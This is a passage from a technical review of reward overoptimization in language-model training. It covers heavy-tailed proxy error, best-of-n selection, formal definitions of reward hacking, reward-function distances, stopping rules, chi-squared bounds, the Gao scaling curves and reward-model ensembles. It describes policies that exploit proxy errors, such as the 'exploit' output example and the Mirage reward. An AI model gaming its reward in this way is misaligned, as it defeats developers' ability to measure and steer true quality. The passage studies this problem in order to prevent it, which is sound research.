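*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy in KL divergence. One such policy raises the total probability of outputs that score above a very high threshold $t$ to $c/t$, where $c$ is a constant. Those outputs each score at least $t$, so they add about $c$ to the average. As $t$ grows, the probability that has to move shrinks faster than the KL divergence added per unit of probability rises, so the total KL divergence falls to zero. If the true value has a light tail, its average under this policy approaches a level no higher than its average under the starting policy.

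The proof shows that these policies exist, not that training will find them. Best-of-n cannot produce them as easily. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that for a class of moderately heavy tails, which excludes power laws, the proxy reward under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of $\log n$. This bound does not guarantee that the true value will keep rising.

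Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. On text from a language model, Starling 7B-alpha's scores were approximately normally distributed. They then searched for sequences with exceptionally high scores. A policy that produced the best sequence they found 1% of the time would move more than 13 nats from the initial policy and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. They could not search every sequence, but they found no sign of a tail heavy enough to cause this failure.

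### Light-tailed error that depends on quality

If reward models have light-tailed error, Gao and colleagues must have seen true scores fall for some other reason. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the error depends on the true value. Their results for light tails assume that the two are independent, and they give an example where the conclusion fails without that assumption. In the example, true value has a standard normal distribution, and the proxy has normal error with a variance of 4 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and no error otherwise. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large errors, and stronger selection eventually brings the true value back to its average.

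The result is worse if the error varies most among bad outputs. Gui and colleagues prove that selection then converges on the outputs with the most variable error, even if they are worse than average. In one simulation where this lowered the quality of the selected outputs, the proxy's ranking accuracy was still 83%.

For tasks with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Going from one candidate to two helps if a right answer usually outscores a wrong one. With many candidates, the side with the heavier upper tail wins. If both sets of scores are normal, right answers have the higher mean $\mu_c$, and wrong answers have the larger standard deviation $\sigma_w$, the wrong side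 catches up at roughly $n^\star$ candidates, where:

$$\log n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}\right)^2$$

With means one point apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.25, $n^\star$ is about 3,000. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5 instead, $n^\star$ is only seven. These are first-order estimates, and the first is too low by a factor of at least six, because the average maximum of a normal sample grows more slowly than the approximation assumes. But they show that a difference in spread that barely affects ranking accuracy can greatly change the turning point.

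### When the ranking cannot reverse

Plot the average true value at each quantile for two proxies. If the curves cross only once, the proxy that is better above the crossing is at least as good at every n. Let $D(u)$ be its curve minus the other's. Both curves average to the starting policy's true value, so $D$ integrates to zero. Suppose $D$ is negative below $c$ and positive above it. The weight $nu^{n-1}$ increases with $u$, so it is at least $nc^{n-1}$ wherever $D$ is positive and at most that wherever $D$ is negative. Therefore:

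$$\int_0^1 D(u)\, nu^{n-1}\, du \;\ge\; nc^{n-1} \int_0^1 D(u)\, du = 0$$

Proxies that are jointly normal with the true value satisfy this condition, because their curves cross only at the median. The curves for A and B cross twice, at 0.45 and 0.9, so their ranking can reverse once. More generally, if two curves cross $k$ times, the ranking can reverse at most $k - 1$ times. This follows from the argument Gui and colleagues use to show that a best-of-n curve has no more turning points than its underlying quantile curve.

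Real proxies meet the normal condition only approximately. Aouad and colleagues compared the gold reward scores of 8,192 answers per prompt with a normal distribution and found systematic departures, particularly in the tails, which a large search depends on.

A proxy also cannot do worse than a noisier copy of itself, as long as a higher score never means a lower expected true value. Adding noise that carries no information about quality can only make the outputs with the highest expected value less likely to be selected. Without this condition, noise can improve a proxy like A under a large search by making it less likely to select the outputs that A wrongly ranks first.

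The ranking of two proxies can reverse even with light-tailed, independent error, such as normal or Laplace error, where more candidates never lower the true value. In the example with right and wrong answers, a proxy with Laplace error is slightly better than one with normal error at two candidates. With more candidates, the Laplace proxy levels off at 80% while the normal one continues towards 100%.

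### What a test with few candidates can rule out

If two proxies' curves differ only in the top 0.1%, their results at ten candidates can differ by at most 1% of the range of true values. At 1,000 candidates, the limit is 63%. A test with few candidates therefore cannot rule out a reversal under a much larger search.

Tail errors may still be uncommon at the optimization pressures developers often use. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per prompt. The answers in the top eighth of the proxy's ranking were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, and all six involved writing code. One of the six involved InternLM2-7B, which produced a clear gain in the Chatbot Arena experiment. Using it to choose among 32 programs lowered the share of correct choices by 17 percentage points.

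They also tested which measures could predict where limiting n would help. The average quality of the top-ranked answers scored 0.98 and ranking accuracy scored 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The difference is within the margin of error. Limiting n helped in only nine of the 130 test cases, so the comparison is imprecise, but it gives no reason to discard ranking accuracy at this scale.

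The spread of the proxy's highest scores did much worse, at 0.36. This is a reason for caution about methods such as *Best-of-Tails* (2026), which uses the shape of the reward distribution to decide how aggressively to select. Gui and colleagues did not test that method, but the scores alone cannot show whether an unusually high one comes from an excellent answer or a large error. That requires measuring the true value of the highest-scoring answers.

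## What error measures can guarantee about optimized outcomes

A proxy can have a low average error on a model's existing outputs and still lead to the worst possible result when it is optimized. The next table describes a system with three possible outputs and a proxy that scores two of them without error.

| Output | Good | Poor | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% |
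| True value | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Proxy score | 1 | 0 | 2 |

On outputs drawn from the starting policy, the proxy has an average error of 0.002 and a correlation of 0.992 with the true value. It correctly ranks 99.8% of pairs with different true values. Yet full optimization always produces the exploit, so the average true value falls from 0.5 to 0.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that, for any fixed average error, there are realistic datasets on which a learned reward can stay within that error and still produce a bad policy when optimized. In their construction, the bad policy's behavior is rare in the data, and the learned reward is very high for that behavior but correct everywhere else. The rarer the behavior, the less this mistake adds to the average error. Broader data helps only up to a point, because if there are 1,000 harmful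 outputs, at least one of them makes up no more than 0.1% of the data, however people collect it.

Fluri and colleagues also prove that a low enough average error guarantees a good result. In the example, the proxy can rank a worthless output above the good one only if its errors on the two add up to at least 1. The average error must then be at least 0.001, the probability of the rarest output, so any lower average error rules out that mistake. But a particular 100-word answer from a language model can easily have a probability below $10^{-50}$, and no test could confirm an average error that small.

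### Proxies that are safe against every policy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask how good a proxy must be to make such failures impossible. They call a proxy *unhackable* if a change of policy that raises the average proxy score can never lower the average true value. They prove that when policies can choose actions at random with any probabilities, the only unhackable proxies are those that give every policy the same score and those that rank all policies exactly as the true objective does.

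A proxy can rank individual outputs correctly and still rank policies incorrectly. Suppose three outputs have true values of 1, 0.5 and 0, and proxy scores of 1, 0.6 and 0. One policy always produces the middle output. Another produces the best output 55% of the time and the worst 45% of the time. The second policy has the higher average true value, 0.55 against 0.5, but the lower average proxy score, 0.55 against 0.6. Two policies like these exist whenever the relative spacing of the outputs' proxy scores differs from that of their true values.

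Useful unhackable proxies exist when the number of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that either cleans or skips each of three equally important rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

They acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It treats a loss of 0.05, as in the example with three outputs, the same as a catastrophe. It also counts policies that optimization would be very unlikely to find. Nearly every real proxy fails the test, so the definition can't help anyone choose between two such proxies.

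### Distances between reward functions

A distance can grade proxies more finely, but it has to exclude differences that don't affect which policy is best, such as differences in scale. It also has to exclude the effect of *potential shaping*, which adds reward when an agent moves to a more promising state and subtracts it when the agent moves back. Over a whole run, these changes cancel except for an amount that depends only on where the agent started.

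Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that removes shaping from both rewards and then calculates their Pearson correlation $\rho$. They calculate it over a *coverage distribution*, a chosen mix of situations and actions:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The EPIC distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite rewards. For a language model answering a single prompt, shaping only adds the same constant to every answer's score, so EPIC is the correlation on a different scale.

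They prove that optimizing the proxy instead of the true reward $R$ loses at most

$$\text{Regret} \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert\,D}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\lVert R\rVert$ is the overall size of the true reward, and $\gamma$ is the discount applied to each later step. $K$ is the largest factor by which either optimal policy makes something more common than it is in the coverage distribution. If the starting policy is used as the coverage distribution, the distance in the exploit example is only 0.063, but $K$ is 1,000 because optimization raises the exploit's probability from 0.1% to 100%. The bound is then above 700, although regret can be at most 1. Giving the three outputs equal weight lowers $K$ to 3, but the correlation falls to 0 and the bound is still far above 1.

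EPIC was more useful in an experiment where a simulated agent had to go around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues compared four learned rewards and Mirage, a reward they had designed to make the distance misleading. Mirage matched the true reward except near a spot behind the wall, where it gave a higher reward than at the goal. In the table, "mixed" coverage combines random movements with those of an expert.

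| Reward used for training | Distance, random coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
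| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Random and mixed coverage both separate the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones, but with random coverage Mirage looks better than all four. Mixed coverage exposes Mirage because the agent sometimes gets around the wall and wanders near the spot. Choosing coverage that reaches an exploit requires some idea of where optimization will lead the agent.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, criticize EPIC because it can assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically. This can happen when the rewards differ only in how they divide a payment among the chance outcomes of an action. STARC distances remove this difference as well, and are zero only when the two rankings of policies match. They also bound the worst-case regret from both sides:

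$$L\,d \;\le\; \text{worst-case regret} \;\le\; U\,d$$

The regret is the largest true loss from any change of policy that doesn't lower the proxy's score, as a share of the range between the best and worst policies. A small distance $d$ is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case regret. But the constants $L$ and $U$ depend on the environment, so a distance of 0.1 can't be converted into a particular regret without calculating them.

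In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated at 0.856 with the regret from full optimization, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. That is good enough to rank many proxies, though the environments had only 32 states and four actions. In a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance from samples. For a reward equivalent to the true one, the distance should have been 0, but noise raised the estimate to 0.90. The estimate for the exact opposite reward was 1.71. The two rewards were still ranked correctly, but an error that large would make the upper bound on regret useless.

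The standard STARC distance gives equal weight to rare and common outputs. In the exploit example it is 1.41, the same as for two unrelated rewards, so it detects the error that the correlation under the starting policy misses. Equal weighting is hard to approximate for a language model, because nearly all possible texts are gibberish and a sample of them would reveal little about plausible answers.

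### When to stop optimizing

A proxy that is unsafe to optimize fully may still be safe to optimize for a while. Karwowski and colleagues found that the true value fell in about a fifth of their simulated experiments, and they explain the fall geometrically. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction in which the average reward rises steadily.

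Optimization first moves in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90° from the true reward's, both rewards rise. When the path reaches a face, it can't continue in that direction, so it turns and follows the face. The proxy still rises, but the true reward falls if the new direction is more than 90° from the true reward's. Each turn takes the path further from the proxy's direction, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall as optimization continues.

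This leads to a stopping rule. Suppose the proxy and the true reward are at most $\theta$ apart, and the path is currently at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy. The path is then at most $\varphi + \theta$ from the true reward, which must still be rising if that sum is less than 90°. This is the same as requiring

$$\cos\varphi > \sin\theta$$

The left side is the proxy's rate of increase as a share of the fastest possible rate. With $\theta = 30°$, training should stop when this share falls below one half. The developer doesn't need to measure the true reward during training, but does need a reliable upper limit on $\theta$.

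The rule prevented every fall in the experiments. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle could fall. Most runs would have had no fall even without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

In the exploit example, the correct angle, calculated with equal weight on every output, is 90°. The rule therefore forbids any optimization, even though best-of-9 would raise the true value from 0.5 to 0.989. Estimating the angle from the starting policy's outputs would instead give about 7°, and the rule would then allow optimization to continue until the system produced only the exploit.

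### Guarantees near the starting policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) limits the guarantee to policies near the starting one. It requires a proxy to have a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the starting policy visits, but allows the proxy to be arbitrarily wrong elsewhere. It calls the proxy hackable if fully optimizing it gives a lower true reward than the starting policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and proves that its method of correcting a proxy rules out such hacking.

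Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the true gain of any policy that only does things the starting policy sometimes does. With both gains in standard deviations under the starting policy, it is

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy is from the starting policy. It is the average ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the starting policy, minus 1, where the average is over actions drawn from the new policy. It penalizes large increases in probability much more heavily than KL divergence does.

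The bound comes from splitting the proxy score into $r$ times the true reward and a remainder, whose variance under the starting policy is $1 - r^2$. A change of policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under the starting policy times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. In the worst case, the remainder therefore contributes $\sqrt{(1 - r^2)\chi^2}$ to the proxy gain, and the $r$-scaled true reward contributes the rest.

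The next table applies the bound to the exploit example.

| Optimization | χ² | Lower bound on true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 1.1 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Best-of-100 | 9.7 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 399 | −0.26 | −0.26 |
| Full optimization | 999 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The bound is nearly exact here because all the proxy's error is on one output, and optimization concentrates on that output. It is much looser for ordinary noise. If proxy and true values are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, best-of-100 gains 2.26 standard deviations, but the bound rules out only losses greater than 0.61. For continuous scores, best-of-n has a $\chi^2$ of $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$, so the penalty soon outgrows the gain. In the normal case, the bound guarantees an improvement only if the correlation is above 0.42 for best-of-4, 0.76 for best-of-16, and 0.93 for best-of-100.

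Real reward models probably fall well short of what the bound requires at high optimization pressure, even if the earlier estimate of about 0.38 for Skywork and InternLM2 is too low. The bound is better suited to checking one trained policy than to ranking proxies. The policy is better than the starting one if the bound's right-hand side is positive, and may still be better if it is negative.

The theorem also suggests what to maximize during training:

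$$\text{proxy reward} - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the starting policy. A developer can estimate $r$ from a sample of true scores, and can estimate $\chi^2$ by training a second neural network to distinguish the two policies' behavior.

In tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues penalize changes in the situations a policy reaches as well as changes in its actions. They simulated a system that gives insulin to diabetic patients, with a proxy that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin each time barely changed the actions but eventually took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

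They also trained policies on the true reward in four environments, which makes it possible to calculate recovered fractions from their results.

| Environment | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −41 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Pandemic policy | −1.8 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Glucose control | −18 | −0.03 | 0.86 |
| Small gridworld | −1.3 | 0.18 | 1.24 |

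Without a penalty, optimizing the proxy was harmful in every environment. The chi-squared penalty recovered most of the possible improvement in three of them. (In the gridworld, the fraction recovered exceeded 1 because training on the true reward did not find the best policy.) These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward.

In a language model experiment, a larger reward model supplied the true scores. The starting policy scored 16.37. Training lowered the score to 9.16 without a penalty, but raised it to 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty and to 16.81 with the usual KL penalty. The difference between the two penalized scores was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty.

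Adding a penalty to a useful proxy does not always guarantee a gain. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments where some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward, but the lower bound is never above zero for any policy. Maximizing the bound there is still safe, since the starting policy has a bound of zero, but it may achieve nothing.

### Best-of-n and coverage

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive a guarantee for best-of-n from the proxy's root-mean-square error $\varepsilon$ under the starting policy. Let $C$ be the *coverage* of a good comparison policy, meaning how many times likelier that policy makes its outputs than the starting policy does, on average. This is the chi-squared divergence plus 1. If rewards lie between 0 and $B$, and $n$ is large enough relative to $C$, the regret compared with the good policy is at most a constant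 times

$$\frac{B\,C\log(B/\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

The first term falls as $n$ grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good output. The second term rises, because best-of-$n$ can make any output up to $n$ times as likely. The mean squared error on the selected output can therefore be up to $n$ times as large as before selection, and its square root up to $\sqrt{n}$ times as large.

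In the exploit example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.063 and $C$ is 2 for a policy that always produces the good output. The second term reaches 1, the largest possible regret, at 250 candidates, where the actual regret is 0.22. The bound gives a good reason to avoid a very large search, but it is too loose to identify the best n, which is 9. Minimizing the bound over n would also require knowing $C$, which depends on a good policy that nobody has yet found.

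Huang and colleagues prove that even with the ideal n, the regret of best-of-n can be proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ in the worst case, ignoring logarithmic factors. The lowest worst-case regret that any method can achieve is proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, which is smaller when the error is small. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, achieves this. It ignores outputs that score below a cut-off and selects among the rest with probability proportional to how far they score above it. This limits how much likelier any output can become, so the guarantee does not get worse as the number of candidates grows.

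They compared the two methods on school mathematics, competition mathematics and a multiple-choice test, using the language model Phi-3-Mini, four reward models and 8,192 candidates. The new method did better in eight of the 12 combinations of task and reward model. With the weakest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6% relative to the starting policy, while the new method raised it by 0.9%. With the reward model Llama-RM, the two methods performed almost equally on all three tasks. Many of the differences were not statistically significant, and the results for the new method use its best setting.

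The error $\varepsilon$ also has to be in the units of the true value, so a developer would first have to calibrate the scores of a reward model trained on comparisons. Even then, a lower $\varepsilon$ does not reliably indicate a better proxy. For example, a second proxy for the three outputs that scores the good one correctly and the other two 0.09 too high has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.064, slightly worse than the first proxy's. But it always ranks the good output highest, so under best-of-1,000 it almost always selects that output, while the first proxy selects the exploit 63% of the time.

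## Overoptimization curves for language model reward models

Bounds like these are too loose for a developer to use in deciding how far to optimize against a real reward model. The practical alternative is to optimize against the model by increasing amounts and plot the true score at each amount.

### Grading summary metrics by optimizing them

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) tested which metrics for grading summaries make better optimization targets. It compared ROUGE, a commonly used metric that measures how much a summary overlaps with one a person wrote, with reward models trained on human comparisons. A language model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) wrote up to 2,048 summaries of each Reddit post. The researchers kept the summary that each metric scored highest and asked people whether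 it was better than the one the post's author had written.

The best result from optimizing ROUGE came at a smaller n than with any of three reward models, and people preferred the selected summaries substantially less often.

The reward models also agreed with human labels more often than ROUGE did, but ROUGE's agreement depended on which summaries people compared. When both summaries came from models trained only to imitate human examples, ROUGE agreed with people about 57% of the time. When both came from a model already trained on human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, so ROUGE was no better than chance at judging the kind of summary that training was producing. The reward models still agreed with people 62% of the time on those summaries.

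Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an early version of their reward model, using reinforcement learning with different KL penalties. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, people liked the summaries less, even though the reward model predicted they would like them more, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

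### The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted

Gao and colleagues could measure such curves in much more detail because they used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score throughout. They shifted the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged 0 and scaled them to a variance of 1.

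Results on a single prompt can look erratic. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 candidates, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which had a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a definition of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55. The gold model was also imperfect, since it scored the pothole definition above the correct answer.

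Averaged over many prompts, the gold scores follow smooth curves. Gao and colleagues fitted one form for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, that divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the initial rise, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Each proxy has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method.

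Measuring distance by the square root gives the best-of-n form a simple interpretation. In these units, the ceiling that Aouad and colleagues proved for normal scores is $\sqrt{2}\,d$. Dividing by it gives an approximate recovery curve:

$$\frac{R_{\text{bon}}(d)}{\sqrt{2}\,d} = \frac{\alpha - \beta d}{\sqrt{2}}$$

This is a straight line that starts at $\alpha/\sqrt{2}$, which corresponds to the correlation in the normal model, and $\beta$ sets how fast it falls. If $\beta$ were zero, the correlation would be enough to summarize the proxy. Gao and colleagues similarly attribute the shortfall in $\alpha$ to regressional Goodhart, and most of $\beta$ to extremal Goodhart, as the optimized policy produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from.

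Setting the derivative to zero gives the best stopping point. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but it is the value of $d$ at the maximum.) The gain falls to zero at twice the peak's $d$, or four times its KL. For reinforcement learning, the score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL.

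Gao and colleagues found these forms by trial and error, so the best evidence for them is how well they predict new data. They chose the best-of-n form after seeing results up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the gold scores well up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. This was a prediction made in advance, though using sixty times as many candidates increases $d$ by only 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2. The test of the reinforcement learning form was weaker because they had already seen full runs when they chose the form. They fitted it to the early part of each run and predicted the rest. The form also has an infinite slope at zero, so it cannot be right for very light optimization.

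Neither form allows comparisons between methods at the same KL. Two years earlier, Stiennon and colleagues had noticed that when best-of-n and reinforcement learning reached the same average reward, people found the summaries about equally good, but reinforcement learning had moved the policy further from its starting point. Their final trained policies were 14 and 18 nats from the start, compared with 5.2 nats for best-of-512. Gao and colleagues explain that each training step starts from the policy that the previous step produced, so KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Under best-of-n, it grows only with the logarithm of n.

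Best-of-n and reinforcement learning look more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning had the lower gold score at first and reached the higher peak. Which proxy is best can also depend on the optimization method. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but that a less accurate one can do better in reinforcement learning.

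### Two curves that cross

The fitted forms show how a ranking of two proxies could reverse. As an invented example, suppose proxy A has $\alpha = 1.0$ and $\beta = 0.30$, and proxy B has $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.18$. The table gives their gains in gold score under best-of-n.

| Candidates (n) | KL (nats) | Gain, A | Gain, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
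| 43 | 2.8 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 378 | 4.9 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.16 | 0.73 |

The curves cross where $\alpha_A - \beta_A d = \alpha_B - \beta_B d$, so

$$d = \frac{\alpha_A - \alpha_B}{\beta_A - \beta_B} = \frac{0.2}{0.12} = 1.67$$

This is 2.8 nats, or about 43 candidates, which with these numbers is also where A peaks. B peaks near 378 candidates. A developer who tested both proxies with 16 candidates would choose A, but at 1,000 candidates would get a quarter less improvement than with B. The approximate recovered fractions also reverse: they start at 0.71 for A and 0.57 for B, and fall to 0.19 and 0.26 by 1,000 candidates.

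If B's $\alpha$ were 0.9, the curves would cross at about four candidates, while both were still rising. In the original example, the only sign of the crossing at low pressure is that A's lead shrinks from 0.08 with four candidates to 0.05 with 16. Someone who measured both gains precisely enough could fit the two curves and predict the crossing, provided the same functional form held at higher pressure.

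### Whether real curves cross

Two best-of-n curves can cross only if the proxy with the larger $\alpha$, which is better at first, also has the larger $\beta$, so that its gains fall off faster.

Gao and colleagues did not find this pattern when they varied the size of the reward model. With reinforcement learning, they could use the same $\alpha$ for every size, and $\beta$ fell steadily as the reward models grew. Curves with equal $\alpha$ cross only at $d = 1$, where the logarithm is zero, and this probably reflects the form's unrealistic slope near zero. Beyond 1 nat, the curve for the larger reward model is always higher. With best-of-n, $\beta$ again fell with size and $\alpha$ changed smoothly. Larger reward models gave better gold scores overall, and the paper describes no reversals between sizes.

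Training on more comparisons also led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization, although the coefficients varied less regularly with the amount of data than with reward model size.

If larger models and more data always help, however strong the optimization, then validation loss, which measures how well a reward model predicts held-out labels, might be enough to rank reward models. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would hold up equally well under optimization, regardless of how they reached that loss. They plotted the loss against the gold score at n = 1,000 for many combinations of model size and data, and found "some weak evidence" for the idea.

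This evidence covers one family of proxies, which shared an architecture, a source of labels and a training procedure. A larger member of the family may make fewer of the same mistakes. The two reward models in the Chatbot Arena experiment came from different developers, and they agreed with voters equally often but produced very different copies when used for training. Reversals seem more likely between proxies like these, for example if one overrates long answers and the other overrates confident ones. Stiennon and colleagues also compared different kinds of proxy, but ROUGE peaked earlier and lower, so their result gives no sign that it has a useful advantage at low optimization pressure.

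Gui and colleagues show how much a curve can change when only the proxy's input changes. They used four reward models to score the same 256 answers to each problem in two sets of mathematics problems, with and without the question. With the question, none of the eight curves fell by a statistically clear amount. Without it, the curve for a reward model called Tulu peaked at four candidates instead of 64 on the harder set, and the share of correct answers then fell by 6 percentage points by 256 candidates. The failure disappeared when the researchers hid the question but kept the usual conversation layout, so the unfamiliar format seems to have caused it rather than the missing information.

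Real curves can also differ from the shape that Gao and colleagues fitted. Their best-of-n formula, with positive coefficients, can only rise and then fall. Khalaf and colleagues describe a curve that falls and then recovers, and Wahi notes that their analysis also allows a steady rise or an immediate fall. Fitting the best-of-n formula to a proxy that starts badly and improves later would give a misleading forecast.

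### How much optimization a set of labels supports

The reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons lowered it only to 0.686, while 8,000 lowered it to 0.655. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times gave 0.684, so the models needed new examples rather than more training steps. The gold scores after optimization showed the same threshold.

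Larger reward models did not need substantially less data to pass this threshold. This surprised Gao and colleagues because it contradicted other results inside OpenAI. They suggest it may be an artifact of their setup, so 2,000 may not be the minimum for other models or tasks.

Above any such threshold, the useful amount of optimization should grow with the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues combine their two ceilings on the gain, one from the KL budget and one from the number of comparisons, into a single law. Up to constants, the best achievable gain is

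$$\text{Gain} \propto \sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget. At first the budget is the limit, which reproduces the square-root rise that Gao and colleagues saw. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, the labels are the limit, and moving further from the starting policy adds risk without adding to what is achievable.

They tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using up to 300,000 comparisons of answers to 1,000 prompts. The predicted dependence on $\log M$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance and fitted better than a linear or square-root dependence on $M$. It held for different proxy sizes, with noisy labels, and for both best-of-n and a method that reweights answers by their proxy scores.

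This means that ten times as many comparisons support about 2.3 more nats of optimization. Under best-of-n, those extra nats correspond to ten times as many candidates, so the number of candidates can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. But in their theory, if one answer in a thousand is relevant to a given prompt, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the upper bound on the gain by only 25%. The law describes the best result the labels allow, so it explains why a curve should stop rising but not how far it falls afterwards.

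Another option is to spend the labels in stages. After some optimization, a developer can collect comparisons of the new policy's answers, retrain the reward model, and continue. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that each of $k$ rounds covers a distance $d/k$ with the same coefficients, and that the distances add up:

$$R = k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

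The last term is the extra gain, which comes entirely from reducing the damage that $\beta$ describes, because retraining starts each round with a proxy suited to the current policy. Taken literally, the formula implies that doubling the number of rounds doubles the best possible gain, which cannot continue for long. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down when the rounds become too short.

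### Ensembles

A cheaper way to reduce errors at high scores is to train several reward models and distrust answers whose scores vary across the models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using openly available models in a setup similar to that of Gao and colleagues. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and most of the proxies had 44 million. In some experiments, they also flipped a quarter of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement between people.

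Each ensemble consisted of five reward models trained on the same data, differing only in random initialization and the order of the examples. Coste and colleagues combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty that grew with the scores' variance.

With up to 12,500 candidates, or 8.4 nats, neither the lowest score nor the penalized average led to overoptimization. The plain average did when the labels were noisy, because one reward model's very high score can outweigh reasonable scores from the other four. At 12,500 candidates, ensembles gave a gold score about 30% higher than the typical single reward model with clean labels, and up to 75% higher with noisy ones. The single models had already passed their peaks by then, so part of this advantage would disappear if a developer stopped each one at its best n.

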